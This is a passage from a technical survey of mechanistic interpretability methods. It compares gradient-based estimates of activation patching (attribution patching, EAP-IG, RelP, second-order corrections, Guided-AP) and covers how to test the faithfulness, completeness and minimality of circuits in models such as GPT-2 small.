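The proposed rule for attention holds the attention weights constant, so a head's output depends only on its values. This keeps the total relevance constant but removes every effect that works by changing where a head attends, so queries and keys would always score zero. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads would lose most of their score, because they work by changing where the name mover heads attend.

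How much of a patch's effect is lost by freezing the attention weights depends on the patch. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, freezing them preserved 90% of the effect of swapping a model's whole state. The loss could be much larger when patching a single component that mainly redirects attention.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left the attention rule out of their experiments. They used the rules for normalisation, activation functions and linear layers on GPT-2 and Pythia, and added the halving rule for Qwen2 and Gemma-2-2B, which have gated products. The version of RelP they tested therefore doesn't address saturated attention, which may be one reason it improved estimates less for attention outputs than for the other component types. They applied the rules together, so their results don't show how much each one contributes. Switching the rules on one at a time would show this, with only one more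 backward pass per combination.

RelP takes the same two forward passes and one backward pass as attribution patching, but it also requires choosing and implementing rules for each architecture. For any smooth M, the error of a gradient estimate becomes negligible compared with the patch as the patch gets smaller. RelP's coefficients are no longer gradients, so its error may not. In the LayerNorm example, lengthening the stream by 1% gives an error of 0.01, and lengthening it by 0.1% gives an error of 0.001, so the error stays as large as the patch. The case for RelP is therefore empirical. The high correlations on GPT-2 support using it there, but the weaker results on Qwen2-7B show that researchers have to compare it with activation patching again on each new architecture.

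### Integrated gradients for one component or for every connection

With enough points, IG on a single component gives the exact effect that activation patching measures. But each point requires a forward and a backward pass, while activation patching needs only one forward pass in total. IG saves compute only when many components share the same passes, and sharing changes what the scores estimate.

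One way to share passes among components is to work through the model one layer at a time, as Marks and colleagues did in 2024 for features from sparse autoencoders. As Hanna and colleagues describe it, the method blends the clean and corrupted activations of components that the model computes in parallel, such as one block of attention heads, and then moves on to the next block. The compute required therefore grows with the number of layers. For the 12 attention layers of GPT-2 small, five interpolation points per layer would take 60 forward and 60 backward passes. That is about as much compute as 180 forward passes, which is more than patching all 144 heads exactly would take. The layer-by-layer approach saves compute when each layer has thousands of neurons or features.

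Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the method that Hanna and colleagues introduced, shares its passes across the whole model. It blends the two prompts at the input, where the model has turned tokens into embeddings:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store the output of every component.
2. Blend the two sets of embeddings, with a fraction k/m from the clean prompt and the rest from the corrupted one.
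3. Run the model on the blend, take a backward pass, and record the gradient at the input of every component.
4. Repeat for k = 1, 2, …, m and average the m gradients.
5. For each edge from component u to component v, multiply the change in u's output by the average gradient at v's input.

As a formula, with z for a component's output on the clean prompt and z′ for its output on the corrupted one:

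score of edge u → v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(blend k)

The last blend is the clean prompt, so with m = 1 the method is the same as plain edge attribution patching. Hanna and colleagues replace M with a loss, −M, which reverses the sign of every score. They chose m = 5 after finding that circuits barely changed once m was above 2. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend far more points, 20 to 300, to approximate the integral to within 5%. Hanna and colleagues suggest that a small m may be enough because the clean and corrupted activations may be close together, or because finding circuits may not require an accurate integral.

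EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the gradient of this metric is zero on the clean run but generally nonzero on the other blends.

Using more interpolation points does not make EAP-IG scores converge to the measured effects. A blend of the embeddings for "John" and "Mary" does not correspond to a real token, and the output of a head in layer 5 may not change linearly as the embeddings change. More importantly, activation patching changes one component or edge and keeps everything upstream in its clean state, while EAP-IG changes activations throughout the model at once.

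A small invented model shows the effect on the scores. Components A and B both fall steadily from 1 to 0 as the clean prompt is blended into the corrupted one. The output M is A × B in the version where both components are required, and A + B − A × B in the version where either is enough. The shared IG column assumes many evenly spaced points along the blend.

| Model | Measured effect of A | Attribution patching | Shared IG |
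|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Either enough | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In each version, M falls by 1 when both components change, and shared IG divides that change equally between them. Attribution patching matches the measured effect of A exactly in both versions, while shared IG gets it wrong in both. But in the second version, only shared IG shows that A and B matter at all. This mismatch is an error if the goal is to match single-component effects, but it may be an advantage for building a circuit.

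This could help explain puzzling results from Hanna and colleagues, who compared edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG with exact patching on the edges of GPT-2 small over six tasks. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the measured effects, higher than EAP's. But EAP-IG did not have consistently lower error, and its Kendall's tau was worse. Its top-ranked edges generally overlapped more with the true top edges than EAP's did, but only for lists of up to about 50 edges. Even so, its circuits preserved more of the model's behaviour on several tasks.

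Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients from just the clean and corrupted runs. This two-point average overestimates the effect by half in the sigmoid example, but it produced circuits about as good as those from EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. The method takes two forward and two backward passes, so it is a sensible first upgrade from plain attribution patching.

### Which remedy to try

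The papers that introduced AtP*, EAP-IG and RelP do not compare the three methods on the same components, prompts and statistics. Kramár and colleagues ranked queries, keys, values, head outputs and neurons in Pythia models, using log-probability. Hanna and colleagues scored edges and could not include AtP* because it had no public implementation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correlated scores for whole layer outputs and the residual stream, using the logit difference. They compared RelP with IG only on the circuits each produced for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, and left out AtP*. A high correlation for RelP and a search that takes little compute for AtP* therefore don't indicate which method would do better in a new study.

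A researcher can compare methods on a small sample, because the measured effects serve as the reference for all of them. Some components can be patched directly instead of estimated. Patching the residual stream of GPT-2 small at each layer and token position of a 15-token prompt takes 180 forward passes, and plain attribution patching estimates these components worst. If no single cause of the disagreement stands out, the researcher can also try second-order corrections, which estimate the curvature directly.

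The table lists the number of passes needed for one prompt pair, where m is the number of IG points and L is the number of layers. Plain attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

| Cause | Symptom | Remedy | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean activation on a flat part of a curve | Estimate near zero; M changes late in a gradual patch | IG, one layer at a time | About m forward and m backward per layer, plus 2 forward |
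| Saturated attention | Query or key has a low estimate, but the patch changes an attention weight a lot | Recompute the softmax | Plain method plus less than 2 forward |
| Cancelling paths | Low estimate; direct effect much larger than total effect | GradDrop, then an exact check | Plain method plus L backward, or (L + 1)/2 with reuse |
| Normalisation after a large change | Poor estimates for the residual stream and first layer | Constant divisor, or exact patching | 2 forward and 1 backward, or 1 forward per component plus 2 |
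| Curved activation function | Larger errors before the function than after it | Patch after the function, or RelP's rule | 2 forward and 1 backward |
| Gated product | Scores of the two factors add up to about twice their joint effect | RelP's halving rule | 2 forward and 1 backward |
| Metric with zero gradient on the clean run | Every estimate is zero | Logit difference, or EAP-IG | 2 forward and 1 backward, or m + 1 forward and m backward |

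## Flagging doubtful estimates and spending exact measurements

Suppose a researcher can run only 256 exact patches in a layer with 14,336 neurons. Researchers usually patch the 256 neurons with the largest estimates by absolute value, a step Kramár and colleagues call verification.

Verification misses important components whose estimates are near zero, because they rank far down the list. Doubling the budget to 512 would still leave 96% of the neurons unchecked. The finished checks don't reveal these misses, because they cover only neurons that already looked important. They also don't correct the remaining estimates, even if most of the checked ones turn out to be too high.

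### Patching random subsets to bound what was missed

Kramár and colleagues propose a test for missed effects that patches many components at once:

1. Pick a prompt pair at random and put each component in a set with probability p.
2. Patch the whole set in one run and record the change in M.
3. Repeat this many times with new sets.
4. For each component, take the average change over the sets that contain it and subtract the average over the sets that don't.

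Every run gives some information about every component. If the effect of patching a set is the sum of its members' separate effects, the difference in step 4 is an unbiased estimate of the component's average effect. Pairwise interactions bias this estimate by p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. A smaller p reduces the bias, but fewer runs then include any given component.

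The differences are noisy because the other members of each set also change M. Kramár and colleagues therefore use them to compute an upper limit on missed effects. For each component outside the verified list, they test whether the data rule out an effect of size θ or more:

t = (θ − |difference|) / standard error of the difference

The limit is the smallest θ that the test rules out for every unverified component at the chosen confidence level. Because every component has to pass, the confidence level needs no further correction for the number of tests.

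With 10,000 runs and p = 0.1, about 1,000 sets contain a given component and 9,000 do not. If the changes in M have a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups, the standard error of the difference between their means is 0.01. A component with a difference of 0.02 then has a 99% upper limit of about 0.043. But even if 10,000 unverified components all had no effect, the largest difference among them would be about 0.04 by chance, which puts the upper limit for the whole list near 0.06. Halving that limit would take four times as many runs.

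On one prompt pair, those 10,000 runs take as much compute as patching all 10,000 components exactly. The method saves compute when averaging over many prompt pairs, because each run draws its own pair and the number of runs need not grow with the dataset. Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 components with the highest AtP* scores and applied the test to the rest. In an example with one large missed effect, the limit fell to that effect's true size fairly early, while in an example with none, it kept falling as they added runs.

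The t-test assumes that the changes in M are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues suggest a bootstrap as a safer option that takes more compute.

### The second-order correction and the reliability score

Zhang and Wang instead estimate how far each score is likely to be off. Attribution patching uses the slope at the clean activation for the whole move from a to a + δ. If the Hessian H stays constant along the way, the gradient changes steadily from ∇M(a) to ∇M(a) + Hδ, so its average is ∇M(a) + ½Hδ. Multiplying this average by δ gives

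corrected estimate = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The result is exact if M is quadratic along the path. Otherwise the remaining error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and L₃ is the fastest rate at which H changes along the path.

The reliability score compares the missing term with the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M(a) · δ|)

The missing term is a tenth of the estimate at R = 0.1, and at R = 1 it could double the estimate or cancel it. Dividing by the measured effect would be more natural, but that would require running the patch that the score is meant to avoid.

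For a residual stream of 768 numbers, H has 589,824 entries. Nobody has to compute them all, because the formula needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient, and keep the record of operations so that the gradient itself can be differentiated.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient and δ, which is a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number, treating δ as a constant. This gives Hδ.
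4. Take the dot product of Hδ and δ.

In Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

If the patch is large, the curvature at the clean activation may say little about the rest of the path. The multi-step version divides the path into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and the curvature at the start of each one:

multi-step estimate = Σₖ [ ∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²) ], with aₖ = a + (k/K)δ and k = 0, …, K − 1

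The limit on the error shrinks with the square of K. For the saturated sigmoid from the previous section, where the activation falls from 6 to 0, the estimates are:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.0148 |
| Second-order, one step | −0.0590 |
| Second-order, three steps | −0.449 |
| Second-order, five steps | −0.488 |
| *Measured effect* | *−0.4975* |

The reliability score is 2.99, so it correctly marks the original estimate as untrustworthy. One correction step still recovers only 12% of the effect.

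### How well the score finds large errors

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 records of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting a relative error above 50% as large. The AUC was 0.70, which means that a randomly chosen component with a large error had a 70% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would give 50%. At a threshold of R = 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with large errors, with a precision of 36%. Those rates imply about 1,440 flags, about 520 of them correct, and about 65 missed large errors.

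Reducing the score to a yes-or-no flag at 0.3 would give an AUC of about 0.79, higher than that of the full score. Among the flagged components, then, a higher score did not mean a greater chance of a large error, so in this test the score was useful for choosing which components to check but not for ordering them.

When Zhang and Wang split components into quarters by the size of δ, performance was much better outside the quarter with the smallest changes. The AUC was above 0.97 in the other three quarters for every model they evaluated. A researcher knows δ before patching anything, so they can easily improve performance by leaving out the components with the smallest changes. The threshold of 0.3 doesn't carry over reliably. In another test on Pythia-410M, it flagged only 7% of components.

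Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the flagged components, and report that on IOI in GPT-2 small this gave 97% of the benefit for 28% of the compute. The 28% appears to leave out the compute used for flagging. Computing R for a component already requires δᵀHδ, and after that the correction is a single addition. Flagging saves compute only when the flagged components then get a treatment that takes more compute, such as several correction steps or an exact patch.

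### How much the correction helps

The table shows top-5 relative errors, as defined earlier. The last column is for integrated gradients (IG) run separately on each head with ten points.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | IG per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
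| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | not run |

The correction works very well on IOI in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small, but in Pythia-410M a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the cubic remainder dominates. Using five steps removes the added error but leaves most of the original error.

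The errors on the factual prompts are harder to explain, because IG on a single head should be close to exact, yet with ten points it is off by 41% or 64%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, going from 10 to 35 points raised IG's error from 17.26% to 18.47%. Perhaps M changes very abruptly between the points. A mismatch in settings between the estimates and the reference would also produce this pattern, and no curvature correction could remove it. Plotting M along the path for one of the worst heads would help distinguish the two explanations.

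### Head 11 in layer 4

This head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by measured effect on IOI but only 27th by estimated effect. The one-step correction raised its estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, still well below the measured 0.765, and moved it up to 12th. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold.

The correction recovered only about two fifths of the missing effect, but checking heads in order of the corrected scores finds the true top seven after 12 checks instead of 27. Kendall's tau over all 144 heads barely changed, from 0.568 to 0.567, so overall rank agreement alone would not have shown the improvement.

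Correcting the head's score doesn't establish what the head does. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate token head and describe its attention pattern as diagonal. That pattern better fits a previous token head, which attends from each token to the one before it. According to Wang and colleagues, duplicate token heads attend mainly from the second "John" to the first.

### Does the error come from later layers?

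Zhang and Wang base their conclusion that later layers cause most of the error mainly on MLP neurons patched before the activation function. Write z for the neuron's input, h = f(z) for its output, and G for the metric as a function of h. The chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = G′(h) · f″(z) + G″(h) · f′(z)²

The first term comes from the neuron's own curvature, scaled by the slope of everything after it, and the second comes from curvature in later layers. Zhang and Wang compared d²M/dz² with f″(z) alone. They found that d²M/dz² was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z) and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). When they used ½f″(z)δ² as a correction, the error exceeded 750%.

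These results don't isolate the later layers' contribution to the curvature, because both comparisons leave out G′(h). If f(z) = z² and G(h) = 3h, everything after the neuron is linear, but d²M/dz² is 6, three times f″(z). G′(h) also differs between neurons, so the correlation could vanish even if all the curvature came from f.

Patching after the activation function is a better test because it removes the first term. In the Pythia-410M comparison described earlier, this cut the median error from 35.2% to 4.3%, so most of the error for these neurons seems to be local, which contradicts the general claim. For attention head outputs, the claim is true almost by definition, because the head's output joins the residual stream through linear operations.

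### What the correction costs

Zhang and Wang argue that IG is infeasible for large models because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B. This figure is for running IG separately on each of 1,024 heads with 10 points per head, which takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. IG with passes shared across heads, as in EAP-IG, would need only ten forward and ten backward passes. Exact patching needs one forward pass per head, about a thirtieth of the compute of per-head IG, so at the same speed it would take less than one GPU-day.

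The second-order correction has the same problem. Computing a separate product for each head takes at least one extra backward pass per head, or about as much compute as two exact patches. Zhang and Wang also describe a shared version that covers all components in two backward passes, but its product for component i is Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ, which includes i's interactions with every other component. In the earlier example with M = A × B, attribution patching gives the correct effect of −1 for A, and the shared correction changes it to −0.5, the same value that shared IG gives.

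These interactions can be large. In Qwen3-8B on IOI, Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio of the combined size of a head's interaction terms to the head's own curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 in a group of 32 heads and 77.2 across all 1,152. The accuracy figures in the table above follow per-head IG so closely that they probably come from separate calculations for each head, but the low compute requirement applies to the shared calculation.

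The timings support using the correction only in a limited role. On Qwen3 attention heads, Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches, because the patches ran in batches and the products ran one at a time. The shared version still takes little compute and can be used to choose which components to check, since an exact patch would reveal any score inflated by interactions.

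### Guided-AP: learning the error from a small sample

Exact patches can also improve the estimates of components that nobody patches. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, relies on errors that many components share. In its single-prompt form, with a budget of 256 patches per layer, it works like this:

1. Compute all the estimates by attribution patching.
2. Patch 64 neurons drawn equally from eight groups, sorted by the size of their estimates.
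3. Subtract each estimate from its measured effect and take the median of the 64 differences.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the largest remaining estimates.
5. Add the median to every estimate that has no measured value.

If the median difference is −0.003, estimates of 0.010, 0.002 and −0.005 become 0.007, −0.001 and −0.008. Their signed order stays the same, but the third now has the largest absolute value.

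The shift can reduce error, but it uses 64 checks that would otherwise go to the largest estimates. The method therefore works when most errors have the same sign and similar sizes. On Gemma-2-9B, its mean absolute error was lower than that of verification alone at equal runtime, by 17% on IOI, 26% on facts and 20% on subject-verb agreement. Shifting by the sampled median gave 96% to 97% of the benefit of the best possible shift. Using the mean instead cut the IOI gain from 17% to 5%, because a few large errors pulled the mean away from the typical error.

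The next table compares methods on 30 groups of IOI prompts in the same model. Each method that selects neurons could select at most 256.

| Method | Relative error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Verification | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| Second-order, one step | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Second-order, five steps | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| IG per neuron, eight points | 1.313% | 147.10 |
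| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patching of all neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. Guided-AP was the most accurate of the approximations on all three tasks. However, the errors were already small, and both Guided-AP and verification found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The shift is therefore useful for adding up thousands of small effects, but it does little to help choose a few neurons for a circuit.

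Whether it saves time depends on the accuracy required. To reach a 1% error on IOI, verification needed 2,416 checks and took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject-verb agreement, verification needed 32 checks and was faster than Guided-AP. On facts, Guided-AP with this budget missed the target, with an error of 1.20%.

### Learning errors across prompts

The second form of Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on calibration prompts, covering 13% to 18% of the attention heads. They then added each measured head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error of the dataset averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact patches on the new prompts. Using the average measured effects in place of the corrected estimates gave 6 to 15 times as much error.

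The gain did not extend to the other tasks. On subject-verb agreement, the improvement was too uncertain to establish. On IOI, the correction failed to help Qwen3-8B and raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves 0.15. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias in the failed case, because they measured each head mostly on prompts where its estimate was large, and the estimate's errors may be different on other prompts.

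Past errors can also guide which heads to check on later prompts, based on the size of the errors rather than their sign. A head whose errors are large but cancel across prompts needs no average correction, yet it is one of the best heads to check. On IOI with 16 checks per prompt, learned selection reduced the error by 12% in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with verification using the same projected compute over 10,000 prompts.

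Calibration becomes worthwhile only over many prompts. Where the average correction helped, it was projected to break even after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Learned selection needed 1,900 to 24,000 at the smallest budget. For an analysis of 100 prompts, plain verification was better in every setting.

### A procedure for spending the budget

1. Count the forward passes that exact patching would take, which is the number of components times the number of prompt pairs. If that is affordable, patch everything. This will often be true for attention heads and whole layers.
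2. Otherwise, compute attribution patching estimates on all the prompts, and patch neurons after their activation function.
3. Decide the smallest effect that would change the conclusion, and call it θ.
4. Verify the components in order of their absolute estimates until a long run of checks finds no effect above θ.
5. Run the shared second-order correction once per prompt. Patch any component whose score rises above θ, whatever its original rank.
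6. If a missed component would matter, run the random-subset test on the rest. Stop if the upper limit is below θ. If it isn't, patch the components with the largest differences and add more runs. On a single prompt pair, it may be simpler to patch fixed blocks of components and search only the blocks with large effects.
7. If the analysis adds up many small effects, keep 32 to 64 checks per layer for a sample across all sizes of estimate. Apply the median shift if most of the sampled errors have the same sign.
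8. Learn corrections for individual components only when the analysis covers thousands of prompts. Choose the calibration prompts for each component at random, and keep the corrections only if they reduce the error on held-out prompts.

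## Testing the circuit as a whole

A circuit is a claim about a whole set of components or edges, so scores for individual ones are not enough to test it. The test requires a joint intervention, in which a researcher ablates everything outside the set in a single run and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

### Turning scores into a circuit

The simplest selection rule is a threshold, which keeps every edge whose absolute score exceeds a chosen value. Top-k selection keeps a fixed number of edges instead. This makes methods easier to compare, because their scores may be on different scales. Both rules look at each edge separately, so they can select edges that lead nowhere. Take an invented model with five edges:

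| Edge | Absolute score |
|---|---|
| Embeddings → head 1 | 5 |
| Head 1 → head 2 | 0.1 |
| Head 2 → logits | 3 |
| Embeddings → MLP | 1 |
| MLP → logits | 2 |

The top three edges have scores of 5, 3 and 2, but they don't form a path from the embeddings to the logits. Head 1 has no outgoing edge, and head 2 and the MLP have no incoming ones. Pruning these nodes leaves an empty circuit.

The greedy search that Hanna and colleagues use starts at the logits and works backwards. At each step, it adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that feed a node already in the circuit. This guarantees that every node leads to the output, but not that every node receives something from the input. With a limit of three edges, the search picks head 2 → logits, MLP → logits and embeddings → MLP. Pruning then removes head 2, which has no input, but the path through the MLP remains.

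Empty circuits also occur in practice. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, pruning removed every edge from the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits that edge attribution patching (EAP) produced, and greedy search did not prevent it.

ACDC (automated circuit discovery), a 2023 method by Conmy and colleagues, finds a circuit by working backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time and permanently removing it if the output barely changes. Each edge is therefore tested with the earlier removals in place, which is impossible when edges are scored independently. ACDC needs many more forward passes than EAP, so Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. On the docstring task, this combination recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone.

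### Measuring circuit faithfulness

To test a set of edges, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt and give each node v a mixture of inputs:

input to v = Σᵤ [ iᵤᵥ · zᵤ + (1 − iᵤᵥ) · z′ᵤ ]

The switch iᵤᵥ is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. z′ᵤ is u's output on the corrupted prompt, and zᵤ is its output in the current run. zᵤ can differ from its clean value because u's inputs may be partly corrupted. A single edge's score doesn't reflect this, since patching one edge leaves all the others intact.

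Circuit faithfulness is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that the circuit preserves:

faithfulness = [M(circuit) − M(corrupted run)] / [M(clean run) − M(corrupted run)]

The 87% figure for the IOI circuit comes from a simpler ratio, M(circuit)/M(clean run). This ratio is close to the normalised one when the metric is near zero on the corrupted prompt, as in the IOI data of Hanna and colleagues, where the metric averages 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. The two ratios can differ greatly on other tasks. For example, one task measures how strongly GPT-2 small prefers the stereotyped pronoun after phrases such as "The nurse said that". Its metric is 0.88 on clean prompts and −3.22 on corrupted ones. A circuit with no preference would have a metric of 0, which scores 0% on the simple ratio but 79% on the normalised one.

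Neither version is limited to the range from 0 to 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit of sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M had a faithfulness of 3.48, so its logit difference was more than three times that of the full model. A circuit in a Gemma model scored 0.07. Lowering the selection threshold moved faithfulness towards 1, but slowly and unevenly.

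A score of 3.48 is not better than a score of 1. A circuit can exceed 1 by leaving out components that work against the right answer, so Hanna and colleagues select edges by the absolute value of their scores. Keeping only helpful edges would raise the circuit's performance but misrepresent the model.

### Exact scores that select a failing circuit

An invented model with three components shows why agreement with activation patching cannot guarantee faithfulness:

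M = A + B − AB + 0.2C

All three components are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A and B are redundant, since either one alone contributes the full 1.0, and C adds 0.2 by itself. M is therefore 1.2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

Noising either A or B alone leaves M at 1.2, because the other still supplies the same contribution. Noising C lowers M to 1.0. The measured effects are therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C.

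Attribution patching estimates all of them exactly. The slope of M with respect to A is 1 − B, and the slope with respect to B is 1 − A. Both are 0 in the clean run. The slope with respect to C is 0.2. Multiplying each slope by the activation difference of −1 gives estimates of 0, 0 and −0.2, so the correlation is 1 and the error is 0.

Any threshold between 0 and 0.2 then selects C alone. With A and B ablated, M is 0.2, so the circuit keeps 0.2/1.2, or 17%, of the behaviour. A better estimator would not help, because the estimates are already exact.

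Denoising works better here. Restoring either A or B alone in the corrupted run raises M to 1, and restoring C alone raises it to 0.2. Attribution patching in that direction gives these scores exactly. A circuit containing only A would keep 83% of the behaviour. ACDC-style elimination also works. Removing A changes nothing, so it drops A, but removing B would then lower M by 1, so it keeps B. The resulting circuit of B and C keeps 100% of the behaviour.

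Combining noising and denoising scores isn't a general solution. Suppose the behaviour needs one component from each of two redundant pairs:

M = (A + B − AB)(D + E − DE)

Noising any one component changes nothing because its partner takes over, and neither does denoising one, because the other pair is still corrupted. All eight measured effects are therefore 0, as are all eight gradient estimates. The version of integrated gradients that blends the whole model at once does find these components. With enough points, it gives each a score of −0.25, although the measured effects are 0.

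### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues test circuits for two more properties besides faithfulness. Write M(S) for the metric when everything outside the set S is ablated, N for the set of all components, and C∖K for the circuit C without the components in K. A circuit is complete if it continues to match the model when the same parts are ablated in both:

M(C∖K) ≈ M(N∖K) for every subset K of the circuit

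Setting K to the empty set gives back the requirement that the circuit match the intact model. The other subsets reveal components that only matter once something else has failed. In the three-component example, the results are:

| Circuit | M | Faithfulness | Largest completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 17% | 1.0 |
| A | 1.0 | 83% | 1.2 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 83% | 0.2 |
| A and C | 1.2 | 100% | 1.0 |
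| A, B and C | 1.2 | 100% | 0 |

The circuit of A and C is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Ablating A leaves this circuit with 0.2, while the full model still reaches 1.2 through B.

A 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only a sample of them. Hanna and colleagues wanted to show that their circuits were complete, but such tests took a lot of compute, and they saw no clear way to choose sensible random ablations.

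Minimality requires every component v in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. For each v, there must be a subset K of the other components such that

| M(C∖K) − M(C∖(K ∪ {v})) | is large

The choice of K matters when components are redundant. Removing only B from the three-component circuit changes nothing, which makes B look unnecessary. But if A has already been removed, removing B lowers M from 1.2 to 0.2, so B belongs in the circuit.

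### Backup heads

The IOI circuit has this kind of redundancy. Eight of its 26 heads are backup name movers, which do little while the ordinary name movers work but copy the right name to the output when those heads fail. These backups compensated in the knockout experiment described earlier.

The backups have small effects when heads are noised one at a time, so a selection rule based on those effects will tend to keep the name movers and drop the backups. The resulting circuit resembles the combination of A and C. It can be faithful, because the test leaves its name movers intact. But ablating the name movers, which reduces the model's logit difference by 5%, should reduce the circuit's by far more because the circuit has no backups.

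Wang and colleagues found the backups by knocking out the name movers together, then measuring which other heads affected the output. A researcher can add the same step to an automatic search by ablating the highest-scoring components together and scoring the rest again. Components whose scores rise sharply the second time are likely backups.

Whether the backup name movers belong in the circuit depends on the claim being made about it. An explanation of how GPT-2 small answers ordinary IOI prompts may not need them, but predicting what happens after someone disables the name movers requires including them.

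### When agreement and circuit quality separate

Syed and colleagues found that attribution scores recovered known circuits well, even though the scores correlated weakly with measured effects on the docstring task. Recovering a circuit only requires the important edges to score higher than the rest, so errors in the size of large scores may not matter. On IOI, only six edges outside the hand-built circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. The docstring correlation is little evidence of how accurate the IOI scores were.

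A method can also recover most of a known circuit without finding a faithful one. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built IOI circuit and found that its faithfulness was 0%. The corresponding circuit for the task of completing an end year was 51% faithful. A single missing edge can cause such a failure. On subject-verb agreement, EAP circuits of more than about 250 edges overlapped more with the circuit from exact patching than EAP-IG's circuits did, but they were much less faithful, probably because they lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP.

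Overlap between the circuits for two different tasks is also hard to interpret. Across pairs of tasks, node overlap correlated at 0.86 with how well one task's circuit performed the other task. But the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) shared 58% of their combined nodes, and the category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit reached 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain that difference.

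The most direct evidence comes from comparing circuits built from exact patching scores with circuits built from estimates. Hanna and colleagues made this comparison on six tasks in GPT-2 small, looking for circuits that contained 1% to 2% of the edges and kept at least 85% of the behaviour.

On IOI, exact scores were clearly better. Their circuits quickly passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off around 0.6. The gap did not appear when the scores used KL divergence instead of the logit difference. Exact scores also had a small advantage on the pronoun task, but only up to 500 edges. On end years and capitals, they had no clear lead over EAP-IG.

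On the category task, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges and neither set of exact scores did, even though the EAP-IG scores had substantial approximation error. Hanna and colleagues advise caution about this result, because the EAP-IG circuit may have reached that faithfulness by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer. A completeness test could detect such omissions.

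These comparisons also depend on the search procedure. Greedy search with pruning can turn a small difference in the score of one early edge into a large difference in faithfulness, so the results reflect the scores and search procedure together more than the scores alone.

The best estimator can also depend on the goal. GIM, a gradient method by Edin and colleagues, addresses a bias caused by the way softmax redistributes attention. When attention to one token falls, the head attends more to others, and if those carry the same information, the effect of the change can disappear. Zhang and Wang found that GIM matched the measured effects of single heads significantly worse than plain attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, GIM's top-5 relative error was 54.7%, against 18.1% for attribution patching.

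Zhang and Wang don't count the poor agreement for single heads against GIM's intended use, because GIM is meant to find faithful circuits of edges, as measured by the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). The poor agreement cannot settle whether GIM finds such circuits, but it does rule out using GIM scores as substitutes for measured effects.

Zhang and Wang report that their second-order correction improves results by both standards. It raises MIB's circuit-faithfulness scores, and on end years in GPT-2 small, the five-step version raises the overlap with the true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. They describe the second result as circuit recovery, but their reference ranks heads by their individual measured effects, so the overlap is another measure of agreement. Finding a head with a near-zero individual effect, such as a backup head, can't raise the score.

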